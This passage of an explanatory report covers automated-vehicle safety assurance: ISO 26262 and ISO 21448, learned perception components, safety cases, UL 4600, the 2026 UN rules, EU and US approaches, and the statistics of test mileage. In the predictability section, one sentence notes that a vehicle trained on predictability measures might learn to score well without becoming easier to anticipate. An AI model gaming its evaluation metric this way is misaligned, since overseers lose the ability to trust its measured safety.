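| Gentler, so that most drivers behind can react | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | C |
| Hard, but only in a less common situation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | C |
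| Hard, but only during a rare evasive maneuver | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | B |
| Hard, at a speed where injuries would be light or moderate | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | B |

The developer has to use the highest ASIL that the hazard receives in any situation, so the brakes in the first row need ASIL D even if they would usually malfunction in milder conditions. Different kinds of unwanted braking can still receive different levels, and *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some under ASIL C and others under ASIL D.

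These ratings depend heavily on judgment. When Becker and colleagues rated unintended acceleration during fast driving in heavy traffic, two analysts agreed on severity and exposure, but one rated controllability C2 and the other C3. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) reports that ratings vary between experts, and even when the same expert repeats a rating, and treats this as a reason to rate pessimistically. The German car industry association publishes tables of typical exposure, which help with one of the three ratings. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that ISO 26262 derives the ASIL from the ratings without explicitly calculating probabilities.

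A process standard still requires someone to decide how safe a system must be. A regulator using a behavioral standard has to defend its pass mark in public, whereas a developer following ISO 26262 records a similar judgment in a rating table that outsiders may never see.

### From the rating to the finished brakes

Each hazard leads to at least one safety goal. For the unwanted stop, Becker and colleagues' goal was to prevent unintended deceleration under all operating conditions. They mention that some manufacturers set a deceleration threshold, such as 0.2 g (roughly 2 meters per second squared).

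The developer then writes requirements for the parts that must achieve the goal. Becker and colleagues derived 198 requirements from eight goals, 91 of them for the brake control module alone. A requirement that serves several goals takes the highest ASIL among them. Developers can lower the level for individual parts by assigning the requirement to two redundant parts, as long as each can meet it alone and the two are sufficiently independent. If programs with different ASILs share a computer, they must all meet the highest level unless the developer can show that they cannot interfere with one another, for example because each program's memory is protected.

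ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. The target for ASIL D is 10 FIT, or one failure that violates the safety goal per 100 million hours. For ASIL B and C it is 100 FIT. The target covers all the parts together, so if the control unit in an ASIL D system accounts for 3 FIT, 7 remain for the sensors, wiring and other components.

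Ten FIT is a very low rate for one car, but a million cars each driving 400 hours a year would have about four such failures annually. Schildbach says that rates like these would generally be too high for people to accept automated vehicles, but describes them as development targets that finished systems usually beat by a wide margin.

Software has no equivalent target, because its errors are not random. Instead, the developer has to use more demanding methods of design, review and testing as the ASIL rises. Whether those methods reduce failures on the road is an empirical question, and following them does not produce a failure rate to compare with a human driver's.

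Verification includes vehicle tests, but the hazard analysis determines what they check for. In one proposed test for the unwanted stop, the car travels at over 100 km/h in heavy traffic while its driver brakes lightly. The testers expose the control module to electromagnetic interference or simulate a software fault that sends a false braking command. The car should detect the problem, brake only as much as the driver asked, switch to a restricted mode and warn the driver. Becker and colleagues could link each simulated fault to an entry in their list of 722 possible causes.

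Access to the developer's analysis is an advantage over testing only from the outside. A car with intact wiring could pass every cut-in test in UN Regulation 157 without revealing what happens when a sensor cable shorts. To find that out, the tester needs the developer's analysis to identify which cable matters.

The last step is independent confirmation. Someone other than the author reviews important documents, an auditor checks whether the team followed the process, and an assessor judges whether the product has achieved functional safety. The required independence increases with the ASIL. For ASIL D, the assessor must come from a separate department or organization, with its own management and resources. Because a separate department can be in the same company, a claim of compliance with ISO 26262 does not always mean that an outside body has certified anything.

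### When nothing has broken

The same highway stop can happen even with perfect wiring and bug-free code. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives the example of an automatic emergency braking system that works as built but brakes unnecessarily because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead.

ISO 26262 does not cover the normal performance of electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) excludes it, as does a draft of the third edition. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* still excluded it when it went out for a 12-week ballot on October 14, 2026. The omission mattered little for older devices such as airbags, because engineers could define what the device should do and had reliable ways to check it. Automated driving depends on interpreting the surroundings, and a system can fail badly at that without any part malfunctioning.

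ISO 21448 covers this missing part, the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). In the road-sign case, the performance insufficiency is perception that is not accurate enough, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that makes the system misread the sign. The weakness may also be in the specification. For example, if the engineers left out an unusual type of sign, the system may have no appropriate way to handle it.

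*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) explains that SOTIF analysis starts with the same kind of hazard list as ISO 26262 but does not use ASILs. Its worked example has two hazards, hitting an obstacle because the car could not stop in time and emergency braking for an object that isn't there. If engineers make the system brake on weaker evidence, it will miss fewer obstacles but brake more often for signs and shadows, so they have to decide how much of each risk is acceptable.

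ISO 21448 calls the limit on acceptable risk an acceptance criterion. A developer might use traffic statistics to set a limit of one accident per X kilometers. The developer then needs a validation target, which is a test result that would support the claim that the system meets the limit, such as no hazardous behavior in Y hours of driving. One criterion may need several targets. A criterion can also be a comparison. For a lane-keeping system that steers when it shouldn't, ISO 21448 suggests comparing the disturbance with a gust of wind that drivers can already handle.

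The standard's examples leave X and Y blank, and each developer has to fill them in. This partly supports the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's complaint that process rules set no minimum level of safety. Two companies could both follow ISO 21448 while accepting different accident rates. An auditor can check that each company chose a figure and gave reasons for it, but would need another source to decide whether the figure was good enough.

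### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behavior:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The developer keeps evidence that the system handles them | The developer changes the design or restricts its use, then tests again |
| **Unknown** | No immediate action, though exploration may reveal them | The developer searches for them and estimates the remaining risk |

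The road sign scenario can move from one category in the table to another. Before anyone sees the car brake for the sign, the scenario is unknown and hazardous. It becomes known when a test driver reports the stop and engineers reproduce it. Once they improve the perception software and show that the car now drives past the sign normally, the scenario is known and not hazardous. Unknown hazardous scenarios are the difficult ones because nobody can count them. The developer can only look for more and argue that the risk from the rest is small enough.

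To test for them, ISO lists test cases with high coverage of relevant scenarios, deliberate introduction of possible triggering conditions, simulation, track tests and long-term driving. The standard has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios, and another for monitoring after release. Its examples of hazards also include unexpected behavior caused by a decision-making algorithm.

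A developer following ISO 21448 could run the same cut-in tests as a regulator applying a behavioral standard. The main difference is that under ISO 21448 the developer chooses the scenarios and pass marks, using its knowledge of the system's weak points. A behavioral standard leaves those choices to the regulator, so one company's car can be compared with another's.

### Components that learn from examples

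Both standards become harder to apply when a component learns its task. Verification means comparing a product with its specification, and engineers can write a complete specification for many car parts. For example, they can define the forces at which an airbag should inflate and check the code against that definition.

Nobody can write a complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like, because people crouch, push bicycles, carry mattresses and stand half hidden behind bus shelters. Developers instead train a neural network on many labeled images, which largely take the place of a written specification. The finished network contains a huge number of numerical parameters, and a reviewer usually can't match any of them to a requirement. Even if the code that runs the network is flawless, inspecting it will not reveal whether the network recognizes someone carrying a mattress.

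Schildbach says that safety goals set in advance are difficult to enforce or verify for such algorithms. The problem starts at the item definition, because an automated vehicle meets so many combinations of roads, weather, animals and other drivers that the list of requirements may become infinite. Restricting the vehicle to a well-defined environment shortens the list. A shuttle on a closed campus handles fewer situations than a city taxi, although it still has to recognize people.

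Schildbach also mentions that developers of automated vehicles often use open-source tools and libraries that were not built to ISO 26262, and that they prefer to work in short, repeated cycles, which don't fit easily into the V-shaped process. A company could solve both of these practical problems with enough effort, but it would still lack a full specification of what the network should recognize.

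Schildbach calls for new empirical methods to validate learned components, using simulation and prototypes, and warns that simply accumulating test miles would take far too much effort. This need for empirical evidence partly reverses the original case for process standards. Engineers trusted the process because tests could not cover everything the software might do, but much of the evidence about what a learned component does has to come from tests. Process still matters, because someone has to select the data, check the labels and keep the test images separate from the training images, but it provides less of the assurance than it does for code that people wrote from a specification.

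### Ratings when nobody is driving

The other difficulty is controllability. ISO 26262 was developed around cars with drivers, and hazards often received a lower rating because the driver could regain control. Schildbach expects the controllability rating to generally rise to C3 in vehicles at Level 3 or above, because the person inside may be unable to take over.

*SaSeVAL* (2021) gives the example of an automated car that fails to receive a warning about road works and does not hand control back to the driver. Workers could die, so the severity is S3, and the exposure is E3. The controllability is C3 because the driver is not supposed to watch the road in automated mode. The total of 9 gives ASIL C. If an attentive driver could easily have avoided the crash, the controllability would have been C1 and the result ASIL A.

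When every hazard is rated C3, the ASIL depends only on severity and exposure. This makes the standard stricter for driverless vehicles, which may be appropriate, but it also removes information. C3 should not be automatic, however, because the definition of controllability that Becker and colleagues quote from ISO 26262 covers people near the vehicle as well as those inside it. If a driverless car brakes gently by mistake, the driver behind may still be able to avoid a crash.

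The lack of a driver also changes what counts as a safe response to a fault. Many older functions, such as stability control, can switch off and leave the driver in charge. A driverless car traveling at 110 km/h can't do this, because it needs enough of its sensors, steering and brakes working to reach a safe place to stop.

*Functional Safety Assessment in Autonomous Vehicles* (Shastry, 2018) proposed revising the ASILs because controllability no longer applied. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., 2026) proposed dividing controllability into two measurable properties. Transferability is the system's ability to hand over to a backup and reach a safe state in time. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's behavior before they have to respond. Each property has classes from 0 (best) to 3 (worst).

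They combine the classes as follows:

C_u = min(3, T + Δ_P)

Here T is the transferability class, and Δ_P is a penalty for poor predictability, equal to 0 for classes P0 and P1, 1 for P2, and 2 for P3. Suppose a driverless truck has a backup that usually gets it to the shoulder, which makes it T1. In some kinds of traffic it also brakes in ways that the drivers behind it don't expect, which makes it P2. Its combined class C_u is then 2.

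If that number replaced the usual C3, a hazard rated S3 and E4 would fall from ASIL D to ASIL C. But Shinde and colleagues use C_u only to supplement the official controllability rating, and developers may not use it to relax an ASIL. The restriction makes sense because, according to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development*, engineers rate a hazard as though the system had no internal safety mechanisms. If a backup both lowered the rating and counted as the measure that satisfied it, the developer would get credit for it twice.

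The proposal therefore does not replace controllability or solve the rating problem, but the evidence it would require is more useful. Testers would introduce faults and record how quickly the vehicle detects them, when the backup starts, where the vehicle stops and how often the maneuver succeeds. They would then compare the results with the performance claimed for the design. A truck might be designed with a T1 backup but achieve only T3 where road works block the shoulder. Shinde and colleagues would treat a gap of two classes as invalidating the claim for those conditions, unless the developer changed the design or kept the truck off such roads.

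To assess predictability, testers would check whether the vehicle moves as others expect, shows early enough what it is about to do, signals consistently and avoids unexplained jerks or hard braking. Stopping abruptly for a pedestrian whom other drivers can't see would not count against it. If a developer trained its vehicle to score well on these measures, an independent monitor would need to evaluate it, since the vehicle might have learned to score well without becoming easier to anticipate. The thresholds still need calibration, and Shinde and colleagues describe their formula as illustrative. Although they propose a process standard, it relies heavily on observing how the vehicle behaves.

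### What the newer ISO documents add

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full international standard. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for ISO to prescribe in detail the process or product characteristics that would make the risk acceptably low. Each project instead has to make its own assurance argument, a reasoned case that its AI components are safe enough.

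ISO/PAS 8800 gives developers a lot of help with that argument. It includes a model of how errors arise in AI systems and a method for deriving safety requirements. A long section on data covers a dataset's requirements, design, verification and maintenance. For a pedestrian detector, an auditor could ask whether the developer had decided how many images of children at night it needed, whether it had collected them, and who had checked the labels. Other sections cover development tools, monitoring on the road, and retraining and reapproval after release. All this addresses the ways a learned component can fail much more directly than a line-by-line code review would. But a well-managed dataset can still lack a kind of image that matters, so the developer also has to test the trained system.

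ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the design, verification, validation and operation of the whole automated driving system. It replaced a technical report from 2020. It requires developers to define risk acceptance criteria and describes how to build a safety case in layers. Its examples include estimating collision rates, training users and writing instructions for emergency crews. An annex applies the ideas in ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

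ISO/TS 5083 has a limited scope, though. According to BSI, the British standards body, it covers only Levels 3 and 4 and exempts any system that was already in operation or under development when the document was published in April 2025. Robotaxis already on the road then are therefore exempt, although their developers can still choose to follow it. Both documents may also change soon, because ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026. For now, an auditor who applies them has to check the developer's work and judge whether the safety argument is convincing.

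## The case for requiring a safety case

ISO's guidance on AI in vehicles leaves each developer to argue for the safety of its own AI components, because ISO could not prescribe one process to suit them all. Supporters of safety cases apply the same reasoning to the whole vehicle. They would let the developer choose its own designs, tests and working methods, as long as it explains in writing why the vehicle is safe enough and lets someone else check the explanation.

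HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) gives practical reasons for requiring a safety case. The engineering company and its partners were advising the British transport department on how to approve low-speed automated vehicles. They decided against prescriptive rules because the technology was changing quickly and the industry had no standard method of assuring the vehicles' safety. A safety case would let developers use different methods while giving the regulator a full record to examine.

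This approach also makes the developer responsible for finding the hazards. Under a fixed set of tests, the regulator has to think of every important hazard, although it knows much less about the system than the engineers who built it. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since 1992. It introduced the requirement after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people, partly because operators understand their own platforms best.

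MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) points out that ISO 26262, a process standard, already requires a safety case. That case covers only functional safety, and MISRA, a consortium that writes guidelines for car makers, limited its own 2019 guidance in the same way. Its working group has since extended the scope to preventing harm from highly automated vehicles throughout their life, from development to scrapping.

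### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car can stop within the distance it can see." Evidence is a record that bears on the claim, such as a test result or a speed log. The argument gives the reasons the evidence is good enough to support the claim, and the assumptions those reasons depend on.

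Developers often leave out the argument connecting their evidence to their safety claims because they think the connection is obvious. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) would require a description of the vehicles and their operation, a safety analysis, test results and evidence of a suitable safety management system, along with a structured explanation of how these together support the claims. Without that explanation, the reviewer receives thousands of pages and has to guess what each one is supposed to prove.

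A full safety case starts with one broad claim, usually that the system is acceptably safe for a given use, and divides it into narrower claims until each is small enough to support directly. The University of York's *SACE*, a method for building safety cases for autonomous systems, breaks this work into 31 activities. It includes patterns for common arguments, which developers fill in with details of their system.

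### An argument about one pedestrian

Suppose a robotaxi drives on city streets at up to 40 km/h. One branch of its safety case claims that the car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle if a competent and careful driver could have avoided the collision. (The figures in this example are invented.)

The developer first has to work out what the claim depends on. With the half-second reaction and 7 m/s² braking from the earlier dummy test, the car needs just over 14 meters to stop from 40 km/h, but only about 9 meters from 30 km/h. If a van hides the pedestrian until the car is 10 meters away, good detection and good brakes will not be enough unless the car has already slowed down. The developer therefore needs a separate claim about its speed near parked vehicles:

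| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car approaches parked vehicles slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see | Simulation, track tests and speed logs from the fleet | Logs that show cars passing vans at 38 km/h with 10 meters of clear view |
| The software detects a pedestrian and starts braking within half a second | 3,000 recorded encounters with no misses, and records of how engineers selected and labeled them | The discovery that engineers had also used the recordings to train the software |
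| The brakes deliver 7 m/s² on request | Track tests and ISO 26262 records | Weaker braking on wet roads that the car is allowed to use |
| The evidence applies to the cars now in service | Records of software changes, and monitoring of the fleet | An update to the detection software after the tests |

The argument needs test results, process records and field data because each leaves something out. The 3,000 encounters show how the software performed, but only the process records can show that engineers kept those encounters out of the training data. Only the fleet's logs can show whether parked vans block the view as much on real streets as on the test track.

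The developer also has to state how strong a claim the evidence supports. If the encounters were independent and representative, 3,000 without a miss would give 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than about 1 pedestrian in 1,000. At a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of no misses in 3,000 encounters would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. But if only 300 of the encounters involved children, the same calculation would support a limit of only about 1 in 100 for children. If a reviewer noticed this, the developer would have to collect more recordings of children, or narrow the claim and keep the car away from places such as schools, even though the reviewer had not shown that the car fails to see children.

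Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt an argument. Some defeaters contradict the claim directly, as when a car hits a dummy that a careful driver would have avoided. Others only undermine the evidence for it. If the test recordings were also in the training data, the software may still detect pedestrians well, but the developer no longer has good evidence that it does.

The wet road is a defeater that a reviewer could find without a test. If rain reduces braking to 4 m/s², the car needs almost 13 meters to stop from 30 km/h, so it would hit the pedestrian who appears at 10 meters. To stop in time, it would have to approach at about 26 km/h. The developer could program it to do so or exclude rain from the operational design domain (ODD), but would have to revise the argument either way.

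### UL 4600

The best-known standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which the American standards organization UL first published in 2020. Philip Koopman, who argued that driving tests leave out maturity, was one of its main authors. The standard sets no fixed tests, pass marks or design rules, so a developer does not have to use a particular sensor or drive a minimum number of test miles. Developers can cite their work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as evidence.

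UL 4600 lists topics that the safety case must address, including hazards, interaction with people, machine learning, software tools, maintenance and the reliability of the evidence itself. Each topic has prompts about things that developers might overlook. Developers must always address some of these prompts, but they may omit others that do not apply or whose omission they can justify. For a pedestrian detector, for example, developers have to explain how they know that the training data covers the people the car will meet.

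Developers who write their own arguments will leave out hazards that never occurred to them, and the lists are meant to address this weakness. Because the standard is revised as engineers learn from failures, a new company can benefit from others' mistakes. The lists do not specify how much evidence is enough, so two developers could answer the same prompt with very different amounts of testing.

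UL 4600 also requires an assessment by someone independent of the team that built the system. As under ISO 26262, the assessor may work for the same company.

After deployment, the developer has to keep checking the case with safety performance indicators, each of which pairs a measurement with a threshold to test a particular claim. For the robotaxi, the developer could measure how often a car passes a parked vehicle too fast to stop within the distance it can see, and set a limit of 1 in 10,000 passes. If the logged rate is 5 in 10,000, the claim is false as stated, even if nobody has stepped out or been hurt. The developer then has to change the car or the argument. With a busy fleet, the developer could detect such a breach within days, long before there were enough collisions to calculate a meaningful crash rate.

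*In use monitoring of AVs*, by British researchers at TRL, proposes a similar link between approval and monitoring. The regulator would set minimum monitoring requirements, and the manufacturer's safety case would specify what else the manufacturer needs to monitor to check the arguments in that safety case.

An indicator is useful only if it is related to real danger. GlobalAutoRegs summarizes research that the European Commission presented in October 2026, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. The results suggest that simple measurements provide useful warnings. But regulators need to predict which of two fleets will crash more often next year, which is harder than recognizing a crash in a recording.

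### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems (ADS). UN Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 agreement on type approval, and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. A country can put GTR 26 into its own law whether it uses type approval or self-certification.

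The rules cover far more than the older Regulation 157 on lane keeping. Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from UNECE, the UN body that hosts the forum. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* says the requirements distinguish features that need a person ready to take over from those that do not. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, an automated driving researcher, describes the approach as independent of technology and use. This breadth makes a fixed set of tests hard to write, since a test designed for a highway truck would be little use for a city shuttle.

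According to UNECE, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the drafts give less weight to "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than to how a manufacturer manages safety, argues that its system is safe, and tracks its safety on the road.

The manufacturer must run a safety management system that covers development, production and use on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft of the GTR, mentions periodic internal and external independent audits. The draft guidance suggests that an auditor would look for things such as a safety policy, clear responsibilities and ways of involving staff in a culture of safety. In July, GlobalAutoRegs listed a proposal to remove the statement that manufacturers should actively develop competence through structured training. The new text would focus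 on whether they have training plans and maintain them. An auditor can check that more easily, but a company with a training plan can still have badly trained staff.

The manufacturer draws evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. It must show that its simulations are credible, because a simulator might model braking accurately but model low sun shining into a camera poorly. A change in June, described in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. A reviewer can then accept the simulated stopping distances and still ask for track or road evidence on detection.

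The manufacturer has to bring these results together in a safety case, which uses claims, arguments and evidence to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organization, notes that a safety case is specific to each feature, whereas the safety management system (SMS) covers the whole company. A company with a highway feature and a parking feature would therefore need a safety case for each.

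The authorities review the evidence and may require demonstrations, audits or more tests. These confirmatory tests check the manufacturer's claims rather than replace them. The June changes to the GTR clarified that most of its detailed provisions on confirmatory track tests apply only when such a test is conducted or required.

Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles, investigate safety problems and use what they learn to update their hazard analysis. Consumer Reports describes prompt notification of critical events, short-term reports on serious ones and periodic reports on trends. Vehicles must also store data about their driving. The June text made images mandatory from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.

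The rules include only general requirements for driving behavior. Sidley quotes the draft as requiring that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision." Regulation 157 gives a laboratory a formula for deciding which cut-ins a car must handle without a collision, but under the new rule someone has to judge, without a formula, whether the car caused the collision. The overall standard, at least the level of a competent and careful human driver, came from a Japanese proposal and leaves manufacturers the same kind of freedom.

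### When the UN rules take effect

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the members of the 1958 agreement on July 30, and the regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months of that notice. *日本が主導した世界初の自動運転システムの国際基準が合意* (2026), from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), lists 64 countries and one region as members, so 14 would have to object. It also gives January 2027 as the expected date. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier estimate of about a month after adoption, but the legal procedure takes longer.

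The vote established GTR 26 as a global regulation but, by contrast, it binds manufacturers only where a country puts it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start that process and to notify the forum in writing if it decides it cannot adopt the rules.

The guidance on interpreting both texts will probably arrive after Regulation 185 takes effect. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum plans to consider a revised draft in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027. Authorities may therefore receive their first applications while the guidance is still a draft. The lack of final guidance matters more for a safety case than for a cut-in test, because two authorities could disagree about the same argument, and under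 the 1958 agreement one country's approval counts in the others.

Some problems are in the regulation itself. In September, the United Kingdom found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. It asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section. A new working group, due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on December 7, has until January 2029 to propose amendments. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA likewise treats the rules as a beginning and not as final validation of the technology.

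The group will also have to consider end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive. Japan noted that it is difficult to see how such a model reaches a decision, reproduce its behavior and find the cause of a crash. This affects safety cases. The pedestrian argument above, for example, relies on separate evidence that the software detected the pedestrian in time, but an end-to-end model may have no separate detector to test. The developer could still measure when the car starts to brake, but would find it harder to explain why it reacted late.

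The Netherlands has suggested handling AI through another management system, which would cover data, model development, testing and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, authorities would not need product-specific AI tests or a new approval for each model update. The rules would then rely more on auditing the organization, but an update can change how a car reacts to a pedestrian even when the organization follows its procedures.

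### The European Union and China

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, in place since 2022, give tests a larger role. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets performance requirements and traffic scenarios, and also requires a safety management system and documentation from the manufacturer. The stated reason is the complexity of automated driving. The authority assesses the manufacturer's safety concept and the credibility of its simulations, but also has its own scenarios and parameters to use.

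Some of the requirements set numerical limits. When a vehicle carries standing or unrestrained passengers, it should normally keep its combined horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s². If it has to stop because of a failure or because it is leaving its ODD, it should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², unless the failure is severe. Other requirements are as general as the UN's, such as the one to respond appropriately to road works and police officers.

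The EU also defines acceptable risk more specifically. It considers risk unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, but a footnote gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative figure. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each operating 3,000 hours a year, would take more than two years to reach 10 million hours. An authority therefore cannot confirm the figure from road experience before approval and has to rely on the manufacturer's argument from tests and simulations.

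The EU's small-series scheme limits each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) provided for lifting the limit, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The same amendment added detailed tests. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and it must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path. Testers place an object on the car's route in several difficult locations, including behind a curve and at the bottom of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

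The EU was able to write much more specific tests for parking than for driving because a parking car moves slowly, in a limited area, and has only a few things to do. Even in the parking tests, the manufacturer specifies the size of the object that represents the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. If it chose an object the size of a ten-year-old, the test would provide no evidence about a toddler. But the authority can ask for additional scenarios, and the general duty to avoid collisions would still apply.

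In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the country's national regulation was based on the draft of GTR 26, with additional and more detailed provisions to fit the national system, according to UNECE. The 1998 agreement allows this because it lets governments set stricter rules than the global ones. China's approach shows that a country can accept the safety case as a common basis and still want more specific requirements for its own market. A manufacturer that prepares one safety case for several countries may therefore still face different tests in China.

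### Safety cases in American law

American federal law does not yet require a safety case for an automated vehicle. In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), which would require one, expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles, and replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework. The bill had not become law when the law firm Sidley described it in early March. Sidley also thought that the United States would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations, but that the text could still influence what evidence American regulators expect.

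A statute could require a safety case, which NHTSA would have difficulty doing through an ordinary vehicle standard because the law requires those standards to be objective. For now, the agency is inviting comments until July 31, 2027, on its voluntary guidance, which may include the chapter on safety cases.

In Europe, an authority reviews the safety case before approval, but under self-certification in the United States, the manufacturer could write the case, judge it convincing and start selling the vehicle without outside review. Consumer Reports supports combining an SMS with a safety case, but warned NHTSA in February against "unreviewed self-attestations." It asked for an independent assessment, by the agency or by outside experts, and said that a safety case should not excuse a manufacturer from meeting federal safety standards.

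Consumer Reports also wants manufacturers to report their systems' mileage as well as their crashes. Ten crashes in a year could mean that a fleet is dangerous or that it drives a lot, and a regulator checking the claims in a safety case would need to know which.

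## Whether passing tests shows that a system is safe

A crash count, even a count of zero, means little without the number of miles driven. A car that has driven 1,000 miles without killing anyone has given almost no evidence that it is safe, because even a terrible driver usually manages that. Critics of behavioral tests think a pass can be just as uninformative, because there may be too few tests to reveal rare failures and the tests may leave out the situations in which the car would fail.

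### How many miles without a death

Suppose a car has a chance p of a fatal crash in any one mile, and that this chance never changes. The chance that it drives n miles without a fatal crash is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

As with the robotaxi's 3,000 pedestrian encounters, 95% confidence that the true rate is below p means reducing that chance to 5%. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

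In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

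Even then, the developer would only have shown that its cars are probably no worse than the average human driver. To show that they are twice as safe, it would have to double the distance. A single death would raise the original requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars were as safe as human drivers, the fleet would need about 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles required to estimate their death rate to within 20%.

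A larger fleet would finish sooner. A company with 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 275 million miles in under two years. But those cars would already be carrying passengers, so the company would get the evidence too late for a certificate it needs before deployment.

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who agrees with the RAND conclusion if accident-free driving is the only evidence. Strigini adds that the calculation assumes the car and the way it is used stay the same.

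### The same problem in aircraft software

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli had reached a similar conclusion about aircraft in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before it failed. Engineers testing one copy would wait, on average, about 1.1 million years for a single failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

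Developers fix the bugs they find, so a program should improve during testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate from that improvement. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

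Running tests faster than real time helps if the system receives inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take about 1.3 years. But flight control software handles about ten inputs a second or more, and driving software also processes a constant stream of sensor data.

Bev Littlewood and Strigini made a related argument in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an assessor begins with no idea of the failure rate and treats every rate as equally likely. After the system has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

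t / (t + s)

On test evidence alone, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. An assessor who had good reasons for confidence before the test could claim better odds, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify enough confidence to show the reliability that aircraft require.

The target for cars is much less demanding. At 25 miles per hour, the American death rate is about one death per 3.7 million hours, whereas the NASA system would fail once in 10 billion hours. Testing therefore takes 12.5 years with 100 cars, but over 11,000 years with 100 copies of the NASA system.

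*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows that engineers can quantify the reliability of safety-related software in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore warns that where they can, a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Scenarios outside the catalog

Supporters of scenario tests reply that most miles are uneventful, so testers should skip them and concentrate on the difficult moments. This saves a great deal of driving, but the tester then has to work out what the results imply for ordinary traffic. The overall risk is a sum over all the kinds of scenario that the car will meet:

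risk = Σ (frequency of scenario i × chance of harm in scenario i)

With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Scenario | Encounters per million miles | Chance of a crash in each | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in sharply | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 |
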